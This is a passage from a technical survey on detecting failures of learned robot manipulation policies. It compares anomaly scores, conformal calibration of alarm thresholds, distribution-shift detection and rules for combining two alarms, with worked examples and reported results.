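For example, the old plan might place the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm, and the new one at 10, 9 and 8 cm. Dividing the average mismatch of 2 cm by the 2 cm that the new plan covers gives a score of 1. The same mismatch in a movement of 20 cm would score only 0.1, since it matters less in a fast, broad motion. Robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score over time, which removes brief spikes but delays the alarm. Each smoothed score gives 90% of the weight to the previous value and 10%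 to the new reading.

Agia's Sentinel includes an older score of this type, STAC, which draws many possible plans at each step and compares their distributions. Both scores detect erratic planning, which is a symptom of unfamiliarity, so a policy that steadily carries out the wrong plan gets a low score.

### Nine scores learned from successes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compares nine scores, none of which were trained on failures. The tests used four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Each task also had an unfamiliar version. In simulation, the camera jumped 10 cm upwards partway through an attempt. In the real folding task, the towel started out crumpled next to a blue spatula. In the spill task, the robot had to wipe with a green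 towel after training only with white and grey ones.

The study counts 16 simulated comparisons, using two measures of accuracy for each of the four tasks in its familiar and unfamiliar versions. LogpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of them. Random network distillation was among the three best in 10. This score uses a fixed network with random weights, $f_R$, and a second network, $f$, that learns to copy its outputs on successful attempts:

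$$s(x) = \lVert f_R(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The copy tends to be inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data. FIPER, a monitor that combines two scores, also uses this one. Distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres was among the three best in only 3 comparisons and never came first.

Using the best-performing score in each setting gives an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer can expect, since the engineer has to choose a score before knowing which one will do best.

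The scores differed more clearly in speed. LogpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which drew 256 plans each time, took 1.45 seconds. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have finished, which leaves little chance to intervene. The learned scores had a different problem, sometimes relying more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

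### A small world model in a data centre

Ward and colleagues trained a world model with only 569,700 trainable parameters. It can be this small because it works on latents from NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a large pretrained image-compression network. Running the tokenizer adds computation that the parameter count doesn't reflect, but the monitor still ran at more than nine steps per second.

The first test used Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a matching slot. The model learned from 1,028 normal runs. To force failures, Ward and colleagues then altered the block in four ways, with 512 runs for each: they coloured it orange, coloured it green, reduced its friction or removed its friction. Predicted variance was generally higher in the altered runs, which shows that the score responds to changes in both appearance and physics. But the test counts every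 altered run as a failure and includes no altered block that the robot handled successfully, so it does not show whether the score can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

For the second test, Ward and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, where the main failure was a dropped cable. They trained the model on 83 normal recordings, set the thresholds with another 7, and tested it on a further 7 normal recordings and 9 failed ones. The results in the table are averages over 32 reshuffles of the normal recordings.

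| Score | Normal runs accepted | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| World model, predicted variance | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model, prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| LogpZO | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that predicted variance did better than prediction error because a forecast can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. Predicted variance led logpZO by 3.8 percentage points, but with only 9 failures that is about a third of one recording, too little to show which is better. Ward and colleagues attribute the much larger gap between these three scores and the two simpler ones to the world model's use of recent history, but logpZO did nearly as well, so history may not fully explain the gap.

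A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so this test covers human errors, not those of a learned policy. In one recording, the score climbed quickly as the robot pulled at a cable that was already plugged in, which gave useful warning before the cable fell. The score had also risen during earlier grasps that the operator abandoned, which were not failures but were rare in the training data.

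### Two complementary scores in VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues combined action-chunk consistency with a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's internal features. They tested two general-purpose policies that follow written instructions, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with roughly 80 attempts each.

These policies start from random noise and refine it into actions, so the internal features vary even when the observation stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by always computing the features from one fixed noise sample. The policy has a separate set of features for each action in its plan, and each position $h$ in the plan gets its own mean and covariance. The score is the largest of the resulting distances:

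$$s_t = \max_{h}\; (f_h - \mu_h)^\top (\Sigma_h + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_h - \mu_h)$$

Pooling all positions into a single mean and covariance usually worked less well. The combined monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for π0.5. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, recall is the detection rate, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds. A score that ranks attempts at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of attempts that fail. That share differs between rows, so values are comparable only within a row.

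| Task | Plan consistency | Feature distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, because it ranks among the top three methods on nearly all of them. The averages over the six tasks support this less clearly. With π0.5, plan consistency alone averages 0.83 and the combination 0.77. With X-VLA, both average about 0.94. When two scores are weighted equally, a weak one can make the combination worse than the strong one alone.

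Individual failures give a better reason to use both scores. Plan consistency worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. Feature distance tended to do better when the robot kept repeating the same unsuccessful action, and it often raised the alarm earlier. But feature distance was less reliable in use. With a threshold set from 20 successful attempts, it caught 1% of π0.5's kitchen failures, compared with 89% for plan consistency.

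Seligmann and colleagues also compared the Mahalanobis distance with logpZO and random network distillation, using the same features. The average areas were, in that order, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.73 for π0.5, and 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92 for X-VLA. The features mattered more than the formula. When random network distillation used features with varying noise, its average for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

### Harmless novelty raises the score

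Harmless novelties caused false alarms in the real-robot tests of FAIL-Detect. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most scores became less accurate when the robot started with a crumpled or green towel, and in some cases they flagged almost every successful attempt. More than half of the 50 attempts with the crumpled towel succeeded, so a monitor that stopped them all would have prevented more successes than failures.

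The simulated camera bump did not cause the same collapse, so the effect depends on what changed. Setting new thresholds using successful attempts in the changed setting also helped, but somebody must first notice the change and collect those attempts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* partly defends the alarms on the grounds that many of the successes under unfamiliar conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be right for tasks that require smooth motion, but when a robot is folding a towel, a slow or jerky success is usually good enough.

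In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) found that a change in an industrial robot's starting pose also set off false alarms when their monitor ran live. Ward and colleagues expect false alarms from harmless changes such as a new background colour.

For *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,852 attempts at a wider set of 18 tasks that involve physical contact, such as inserting plugs and wiping bowls, and marked the frames in which the interaction went wrong. Monitors had to predict whether it would go wrong in the next 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. LogpZO, fitted to normal data from each task, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on 13 tasks and 0.50, no better than guessing, on five others. Qiao and colleagues blame ordinary variation in speed, timing of contact and object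 position, which can raise the score even when the task is going well. The test is also harder than detection because monitors must often predict a problem that has not yet begun.

### Small errors that decide the outcome

The opposite problem is an error that ruins the task but hardly changes the data. Force readings should help, because a badly seated plug may look right on camera but push back differently. Grambow and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder trained on force, position and velocity readings from successful runs. Their robots inserted a plug in an electric stove, drove screws into a battery housing and polished aluminium castings. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for some of the faults; guessing would score 0.50.

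| Task | Fault | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion | Plug rotated | 0.98 |
| Plug insertion | Connector too small | 0.98 |
| Plug insertion | Workpiece displaced | 0.78 |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 |
| Screwing | Hole has no thread | 0.84 |
| Screwing | No screw | 0.52 |
| Polishing | Rigid obstacle on the surface | 0.71 |
| Polishing | Part displaced by less than 3 cm | 0.37 |
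| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 |

Force data clearly helped detect some subtle faults, such as the rotated plug. But a displaced workpiece, which often leads to a misaligned plug and mechanical stress, was much harder to detect. The figure of 0.78 also required one-second windows, and shorter windows gave less than 0.4. The monitor could hardly distinguish a missing screw from normal work. In runs with a missing screw, the forces varied over a range of 27 newtons instead of the usual 37, and an autoencoder may easily reconstruct a signal that varies less.

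Values below 0.50 mean that faulty work tended to score as more normal than good work. Grambow and colleagues attribute the polishing results to the large variation in force during normal polishing, which hides small changes. The displaced part produced the same average force range and variance as a normal run. Adding successful demonstrations may not improve detection. For plug insertion, the area under the curve across all faults was 0.86 with 10 demonstrations but 0.78 with 20, possibly because the extra demonstrations added variation that the model treated as normal.

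Qiao and colleagues tested force sensing directly in their system, MAIA. Its world model learns from normal attempts and predicts future images and forces from the robot's planned actions. Adding force raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.87 on familiar insertion tasks. On wiping, where a hand can lose contact with the surface without any visible change, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.74. It rose only from 0.82 to 0.83 on new insertion tasks, and adding force did not help on new tasks with doors, drawers or other jointed objects.

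Besides measuring unfamiliarity, MAIA uses a second network that learns from labelled anomalies which of the world model's predictions signal trouble. For each new task, the system trains on 10 more attempts. Its overall balanced accuracy of 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new ones is well above logpZO's, but the labels probably account for part of the difference. Qiao and colleagues also used the predictions to choose the safest of eight candidate plans, which raised the robot's success rate from 52.6% to 61.5% over all 18 tasks. On insertion, where the predictions were most accurate, the success rate stayed at 63.3%. A monitor may correctly predict that a plug will jam, but choosing another plan won't help if all eight would jam it.

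## Setting alarm thresholds by conformal prediction

Deciding whether a robot should stop at a reconstruction error of 0.3 or a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16 requires a threshold. Conformal prediction computes one from the scores of held-out attempts. It works with any score, good or bad, and assumes nothing about the shape of the score's distribution.

### From sorted scores to a threshold

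Suppose an engineer has $n$ successful attempts that played no part in training. Scores tend to be lower on their own training data, so reusing it would make the threshold too low. The attempts should also come from the robot running its policy, because human demonstrations may score differently. The engineer then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05.
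2. Compute one score for each attempt and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new attempt scores above it.

The justification is a counting argument, which Guan and Tibshirani (2019) set out in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*. If a new success is of the same kind as the $n$ old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top $n+1-k$ places. If no scores are tied,

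$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The table works this out for calibration sets of 45 and 37 successes.

| $n$ | $\alpha$ | $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ | Rank used | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.10 | 41.4 | 42 | 4/46 = 8.7% |
| 45 | 0.05 | 43.7 | 44 | 2/46 = 4.3% |
| 37 | 0.10 | 34.2 | 35 | 3/38 = 7.9% |
| 37 | 0.05 | 36.1 | 37 | 1/38 = 2.6% |

In the last row, the threshold is the largest of the 37 scores. A single unusual success could set it very high, and every failure that scored lower would go undetected. With fewer than 19 successes, the rank for $\alpha = 0.05$ is larger than $n$, so no score in the list is high enough. A 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 successes.

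Tests on real robots often fall short of these numbers. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* set $\alpha$ to 0.05 but had only 12 to 18 successes for the final step of its calibration on the spill task. Using the largest of 12 scores as the threshold gives a bound of 1/13, or 7.7%. Ward and colleagues had only seven normal recordings for their data-centre thresholds, so their bound could not be lower than 1/8. A monitor whose threshold is the largest of seven scores should accept 87.5% of normal runs on average, and their world model accepted about 88%.

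The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can exceed it. With 37 successes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the true rate exceeds 5% whenever all 37 scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^{37}$, or about 15%.

### One score for each attempt

A robot produces a new score at every step, but neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate calibration examples. A threshold that controls false alarms per step would also stop too many attempts, since one alarm is enough to stop the robot. If every step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an attempt of 100 steps would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. Correlation between steps lowers that figure, but it is hard to know in advance by how much.

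The usual solution is to represent each attempt by its maximum score:

$$m_i = \max_t s_{i,t}$$

An attempt raises an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold, so the bound covers the whole attempt. Steps within an attempt can be correlated in any way, provided that whole attempts are comparable. Ward and colleagues smooth the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum, which keeps a momentary spike from setting the threshold.

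Seo and colleagues instead use a high quantile of the scores within each trajectory. This gives a lower, more sensitive threshold, but a small share of the steps in a familiar trajectory can exceed it. The method therefore does not limit the chance that a familiar trajectory exceeds the threshold at least once.

### Constant and time-varying thresholds

Scores often rise during difficult stages of a task, even when the robot succeeds. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most erratic stage, which makes it insensitive during the others. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* uses a threshold that varies over the task as the score normally does.

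The method divides the calibration successes into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$, which in one version is larger at steps where successful attempts vary more. For each attempt $j$ in the second group, the method finds the largest deviation above the average, measured in widths:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

(The published formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would suit a lower limit.) The method then takes a high quantile $h$ of these deviations and sets the threshold at

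$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$$

Each attempt in the second group contributes one number, so the counting argument still applies if $h$ has the conformal rank.

Suppose the score in the snap assembly averages 2 with a width of 1 while the arm approaches, and 8 with a width of 2 during insertion. If $h$ is 1.5, the threshold is 3.5 during the approach and 11 during insertion. A score of 6 during the approach raises an alarm, but it would not under a constant threshold of 11. However, the varying threshold depends on elapsed time. A robot that takes longer than usual to reach the part may still be inserting it when the threshold drops, which sets off an alarm on a good attempt.

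The study compared both kinds of threshold using STAC, which compares successive plans, on its four simulated tasks with and without the camera bump. The time-varying threshold raised alarms earlier in all eight settings. When the robot placed a nut on a rod under familiar conditions, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352, while a successful attempt took about 151 steps. Accuracy, weighted towards the rarer outcome, rose in five settings and fell in three. It doubled from 0.38 to 0.76 on the nut task but fell from 0.26 to 0.05 when the robot moved a can after the camera bump.

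### What calibration on successes guarantees

Calibrating on successes guarantees only that a new successful attempt of the same kind as the calibration successes raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$.

The calculation uses no failures, so it does not show how many failures the monitor will miss. A monitor that assigned each attempt a random number would meet the same bound on false alarms and catch only about 5% of failures at $\alpha = 0.05$. When a paper claims statistical guarantees for a detector calibrated this way, the guarantee covers only false alarms. The detector's ability to catch unseen failures depends on the score, and only tests on failures can measure it.

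A 5% false alarm rate means that 5% of successful missions trigger an alarm, so the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. In the earlier example of 1,000 missions, the monitor would raise about 48 false alarms over the 950 successes. Even if it also caught all 50 failures, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

The guarantee depends on which data count as familiar. Seo and colleagues include recorded failures, so their threshold limits how often the detector labels familiar transitions as OOD, but not how often it stops a successful attempt.

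### Calibration on known failures

An engineer who has recorded enough failures can limit missed failures instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the counting argument to dangerous situations. Let $M$ be the number of recorded failures, and suppose that a higher score means greater danger. To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of failures, sort the failure scores from lowest to highest and raise an alarm at or above the score with rank

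$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (M+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 45 failures and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is the second-lowest score. A new failure of the same kind falls below it with probability 2/46, or 4.3%.

A 5% bound again requires at least 19 examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. They contrast this with a standard statistical bound that holds with high confidence for the particular threshold chosen. Their formula for that bound requires about 600 failures to give 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 5%. This overstates the difference, because an exact binomial calculation needs only 59 failures if the monitor misses none of them, though even 59 are hard to collect on a real robot.

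Tests of the method used simulated grasps and a network that estimates the probability that a gripper will pick up and carry an object. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Target miss rate | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

They then mixed random noise into the score. False alarms increased, but the miss rate stayed within its bound even when the score was pure noise. In that case, the monitor raised alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

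In a second test, the monitor had to warn when other vehicles came too close, and one dataset contained about 50 recorded dangerous situations. The average miss rate again stayed within the bound. At a 4% target, the miss rate's standard deviation across random divisions of the data was about 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target, although Luo and colleagues describe this variation as very low. Small test sets account for some of the variation, but an engineer who calibrates once could still get a miss rate that differs from the average.

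The threshold depends only on failures, so it remains valid if failures become rarer or more common overall, but not if the mix of failures changes. It also gives no assurance for kinds of failure that nobody recorded. For example, a cracked camera part might score lower than every wedged or misplaced one, and the monitor would then miss it every time. In both experiments, the test failures came from the same pool as the calibration failures.

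Even a recorded kind of failure can go undetected if it is rare. Suppose that 43 of the 45 recorded failures in the snap assembly are wedged parts and two are misplaced parts, and that misplaced parts always score lower than wedged ones. The second-lowest score then belongs to a misplaced part, and a new misplaced part scores below it with probability 2/3. The overall bound still holds because misplaced parts make up few of the failures.

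### A separate threshold for each label

One remedy is to calibrate each kind of failure separately. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) confirms that the standard method does not generally guarantee coverage for each class, and that splitting the calibration data by class does so in principle. The obstacle is that each kind of failure then has few calibration examples. Even if all 11 recorded failures of the stove task mentioned earlier were of one kind, they could not support a bound on the rate of missed failures below 1/12, or 8.3%.

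Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, turn separate thresholds into a classifier that can reject every label. For each label $y$, they estimate $p(x \mid y)$, the density of the input $x$ among examples with that label, and find a threshold $t_y$ from held-out examples of the same label. The output is the set of labels that fit:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{p}(x \mid y) \ge t_y \,\}$$

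The table applies this to the snap assembly with two labels and invented densities. The threshold is 0.30 for success and 0.20 for wedged.

| Density, success | Density, wedged | Labels that fit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Success | Familiar success |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | Wedged | Known failure |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Success, wedged | Ambiguous |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | None | OOD |

An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. By Bayes' rule,

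$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ removes the information about how unusual the input is. If both labels are equally common, the OOD attempt in the last row still gets a success probability of 0.06/0.09, or 67%.

Among attempts with a given label, the set omits that label with probability at most $\alpha$, so a familiar attempt rarely gets an empty set. But an unseen failure, such as the cracked part, is not guaranteed to get one. An ambiguous set is less useful on a robot than in a catalogue of images, because the robot still has to decide whether to continue.

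Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the method returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it also returned an empty set for eleven abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock, whereas a standard network assigned seven of them to labels such as "ant" or "spider web" with over 50% probability. The paintings are weaker evidence because, at about that setting, the method omits the true label for half of ordinary photographs and returns an empty set for a quarter.

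With separate densities, an engineer can add a new kind of failure to a growing collection by giving it its own density and threshold, without changing the others. However, each density does not account for what distinguishes its label from the rest. Guan and Tibshirani illustrate this with two classes described by ten measurements, of which only the first differs between them. The other nine dominate the densities, so many examples receive both labels even though the first measurement separates the classes well.

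Their own method, BCOPS, uses a batch of new, unlabelled data. For each label, it trains a classifier to distinguish the labelled examples from the new batch and uses the classifier's output as the score. Conformal thresholds then preserve the bound for each label. The score relies mostly on measurements that distinguish the label from the new data, including unseen failures if the batch contains enough of them. BCOPS is therefore better suited to reviewing last month's logs than to catching a new failure the first time it appears. Ho and colleagues apply separate thresholds to live monitoring of their gauge-reading robot, with one for successes and one for failures.

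### When new attempts no longer match the calibration set

All these bounds require the calibration attempts and the new attempt to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent attempts under unchanging conditions are exchangeable. The attempts need not be independent, but the new one must not differ systematically from the others in anything that affects its score.

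A new lamp can break this condition by changing every camera image. Ward and colleagues also list changes in operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors, and they call for adaptive calibration or re-fitting in long deployments. If worn gripper pads raise the score of a typical success above the old threshold, more than half of all successes set off alarms. The crumpled and green towels had a similar effect. A change can also lower the scores, in which case the detector may miss more failures without producing more false alarms to alert the engineer.

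A second monitor can watch for such changes from one attempt to the next. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a small network to look at two samples, one from the original data and one from a recent attempt, and guess which is newer. If conditions have not changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is. After $n$ attempts with $S_n$ correct guesses, the method computes

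$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

This works like a fair bet that starts with a stake of 1. A correct guess multiplies the stake by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54, so with even odds the expected stake stays the same. By Doob's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches a value $C$ is at most $1/C$. If the alert threshold is 100, the chance of ever raising a false alert is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the robot works under unchanged conditions. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses.

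In a flight simulator, an aircraft guided by a camera taxied along a runway as day turned to night. The new method raised an alert after 14.5 runs on average and missed none of 100 such changes. An earlier conformal method took 161 runs on average and missed 34 changes. In 300 trials without any change, the new method raised two false alerts. In a hardware test, a robot floating on a granite table repeatedly approached a docking target, and the researchers added a white strip to the target after each attempt. The new method raised an alert at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Two earlier methods raised no alert before the failure.

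Luo and colleagues designed the method to detect gradual changes across many attempts, not to stop a robot during a sudden, unusual event. An alert shows only that recent samples look different. The change may be harmless, and the old alarm threshold may still work.

If the threshold no longer works, the engineer has to collect successful runs under the new conditions, at least 19 for a 5% false alarm rate. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* recalibrated for the crumpled towel with 17 successes and used 13 of them to set the height of the threshold, which can support a bound of 1/14, or 7.1%, on the false alarm rate. Some monitors avoid a separate round of data collection by adjusting the threshold when a person intervenes.

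## Rules for joining two alarms

A monitor with a failure classifier and an OOD detector can raise two alarms, each with its own threshold, so the robot needs a rule for acting on them. The "either" rule stops the robot if at least one alarm goes off, and the "both" rule stops it only if both do. A gate first uses the OOD detector to check whether the situation is familiar, and relies on the classifier only if it is.

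### The arithmetic of "either" and "both"

Suppose the classifier has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, while the OOD detector has rates of 0.70 and 0.10. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that an alarm from one does not change the probability of an alarm from the other, either among failed attempts or among successful ones.

The "either" rule misses a failure only if both detectors miss it, and it avoids a false alarm only if both stay silent:

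$$\text{detection} = 1 - 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.94, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$$

The "both" rule needs two alarms, so the rates multiply:

$$\text{detection} = 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 missions, with 50 failures and 950 successes.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
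|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| OOD detector alone | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Either | 47 | 138 | 25% |
| Both | 28 | 5 | 85% |

The "either" rule catches 7 more failures than the classifier alone but raises about 90 more false alarms. It is worth using if a missed failure is worse than about 13 false alarms. That is probably true for a robot working next to people, but perhaps not for one that sorts parcels.

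The rule also changes the false-alarm limit that conformal calibration guarantees. If each detector's threshold limits its false-alarm rate to $\alpha$, the "either" rule guarantees only a limit of $2\alpha$. An engineer who wants an overall limit of 5% can calibrate each detector at 2.5%, but this requires at least 39 successful attempts for calibration instead of 19. The "both" rule keeps the limit of $\alpha$ because it never raises more false alarms than either detector alone.

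### When the two detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent. Let $c$ be the share of failures on which both raise an alarm. The "both" rule then catches a share $c$ of the failures, and the "either" rule catches $0.80 + 0.70 - c$. The overlap $c$ is at most 0.70, the lower of the two detection rates, and at least 0.50, because the share caught by "either" cannot exceed 1. By the same reasoning, the overlap in false alarms lies between 0 and 0.05.

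| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, detection rate | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Either, false alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Both, detection rate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Both, false alarm rate | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Overlap on failures can remove the benefit of the "either" rule. If the OOD detector raises alarms only on failures that the classifier already catches, the detection rate stays at 0.80. Overlap on successes does more harm to the "both" rule. If glare on the camera tends to set off both detectors, the false alarm rate could be ten times the figure for independent detectors. Multiplying rates from separate tests may therefore be very misleading, so an engineer has to run the two detectors on the same attempts and count how often they agree.

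### Why "both" loses unseen failures

The average detection rate also doesn't show which failures the classifier misses. Of the 50 failures in the 1,000 missions, 40 are known and 10 are unseen. Suppose the classifier catches 38 known failures but only 2 unseen ones, so its overall rate is still 0.80. The OOD detector, whose reference data contain only successes, catches 26 known failures and 9 unseen ones, so its overall rate is still 0.70. If the detectors are independent within each group, the expected counts are as follows.

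| | Known failures caught (of 40) | Unseen failures caught (of 10) | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 39.3 | 9.2 | 0.97 |
| Both | 24.7 | 1.8 | 0.53 |

"Either" does better than the simple calculation predicted because the OOD detector tends to catch the failures that the classifier misses. "Both" misses most of the unseen failures for the same reason. The OOD detector raises an alarm on 9 of them, but the rule discards most of those alarms because the classifier does not raise one too. Improving the OOD detector would hardly help, since "both" cannot catch more unseen failures than the classifier does.

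The problem is worse if the reference data also include recorded failures. A perfect OOD detector and a perfect classifier of known failures then never raise an alarm on the same mission, so the "both" rule catches none of the 50 failures. Seo and colleagues in effect use the "either" rule with such data, since their robot avoids known failures as well as OOD situations.

### A gate with a cautious fallback

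A gate prevents the robot from relying on a classifier's overconfident labels in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early example for a robot that navigates by camera. A neural network predicts collisions from the camera images, and an autoencoder checks whether the images are familiar. The robot trusts the network when they are, and otherwise switches to a cautious behaviour that does not depend on the network.

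In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In new environments, it moved cautiously and collected training data, so unfamiliar places could become familiar later. This design is closer to pairing a failure classifier with an OOD detector than many later monitors are, although it covers only collisions.

If the fallback is to stop, a gate stops the robot in the same situations as the "either" rule, because the robot stops when the situation is unfamiliar or when the classifier raises an alarm in a familiar one. The rates in the running example would again be 0.94 and 0.145. The gate helps when the fallback is milder, such as slowing down. Of the 950 successful missions, 95 would then continue at a cautious pace and about 43 would stop because of a false alarm from the classifier. Harmless novelty would slow the robot, but it could still finish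 the job.

A gate also affects which diagnosis the robot acts on. Suppose the classifier in the snap assembly labels a cracked part as wedged. Under "either", the robot might back out and try again, which could damage the part further. With a gate, the robot ignores the label if the OOD detector flags the situation as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues also check for unfamiliarity before failure.

Richter and Roy write that their method allows deployment in arbitrary environments without concern for whether the system has had the right training. That claim depends on the autoencoder detecting every unfamiliar image that matters. If it reconstructs one too well, the robot uses a prediction it should ignore. The fallback must also be safe in places its designers did not anticipate.

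Knowing what looks unfamiliar may help the robot choose a better fallback. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds OOD detection to learned navigation policies and identifies the parts of the image that caused the alarm, which simple recovery rules can then use. The method needs no recorded failures, so it has no failure classifier whose output the OOD detector could override.

### Sentinel and the "either" rule

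Measurements of the "either" and "both" rules come from two monitors for learned policies, Sentinel and FIPER. Neither pairs an OOD detector with a classifier trained on failures, so their results are evidence about the joining rules but not about the full combination.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, designed Sentinel for two types of failure. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. STAC, the score that compares successive plans, detects this by adding up the differences over the attempt. In the other type, the policy steadily does the wrong thing, such as dropping a cloth short of the object it should cover. A vision-language model checks for this by comparing the video so far with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write questions about the video, answer them and give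 a verdict of "ok" or "failure". It was not trained on labelled failures of these robots.

The tests used simulated robots that closed a box or covered an object, and a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold from 50 successes for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate. The last column applies the formula for independent detectors to their separate results.

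| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Either, measured | Either, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, mainly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% | 100%, 14% |
| Box, mainly steady failures | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering an object | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% | 87%, 14% |
| Real chair | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 98%, 10% |

The measured rates are within about 3 percentage points of the calculated ones, so the two parts behaved almost independently. This is plausible because one compares planned actions while the other judges a video. The real test had only 10 failures and 10 successes, so one attempt changes a rate by 10 points.

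Most failures in the covering task were steady mistakes. STAC caught only 12% of all failures, and the vision-language model made nearly all the other detections. A rule requiring both alarms could not have caught more than that 12%.

The "either" rule is practical only if each part raises few false alarms. On the covering task, GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95% of successful attempts when it judged videos, and adding STAC could not have reduced that figure. Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this task, with a majority vote over three prompts, which lowered the false alarm rate to 7%. On the box task, GPT-4o did better, with 9% false alarms against 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An engineer who had to choose one model in advance could therefore expect more false alarms than the table shows. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge the videos more reliably.

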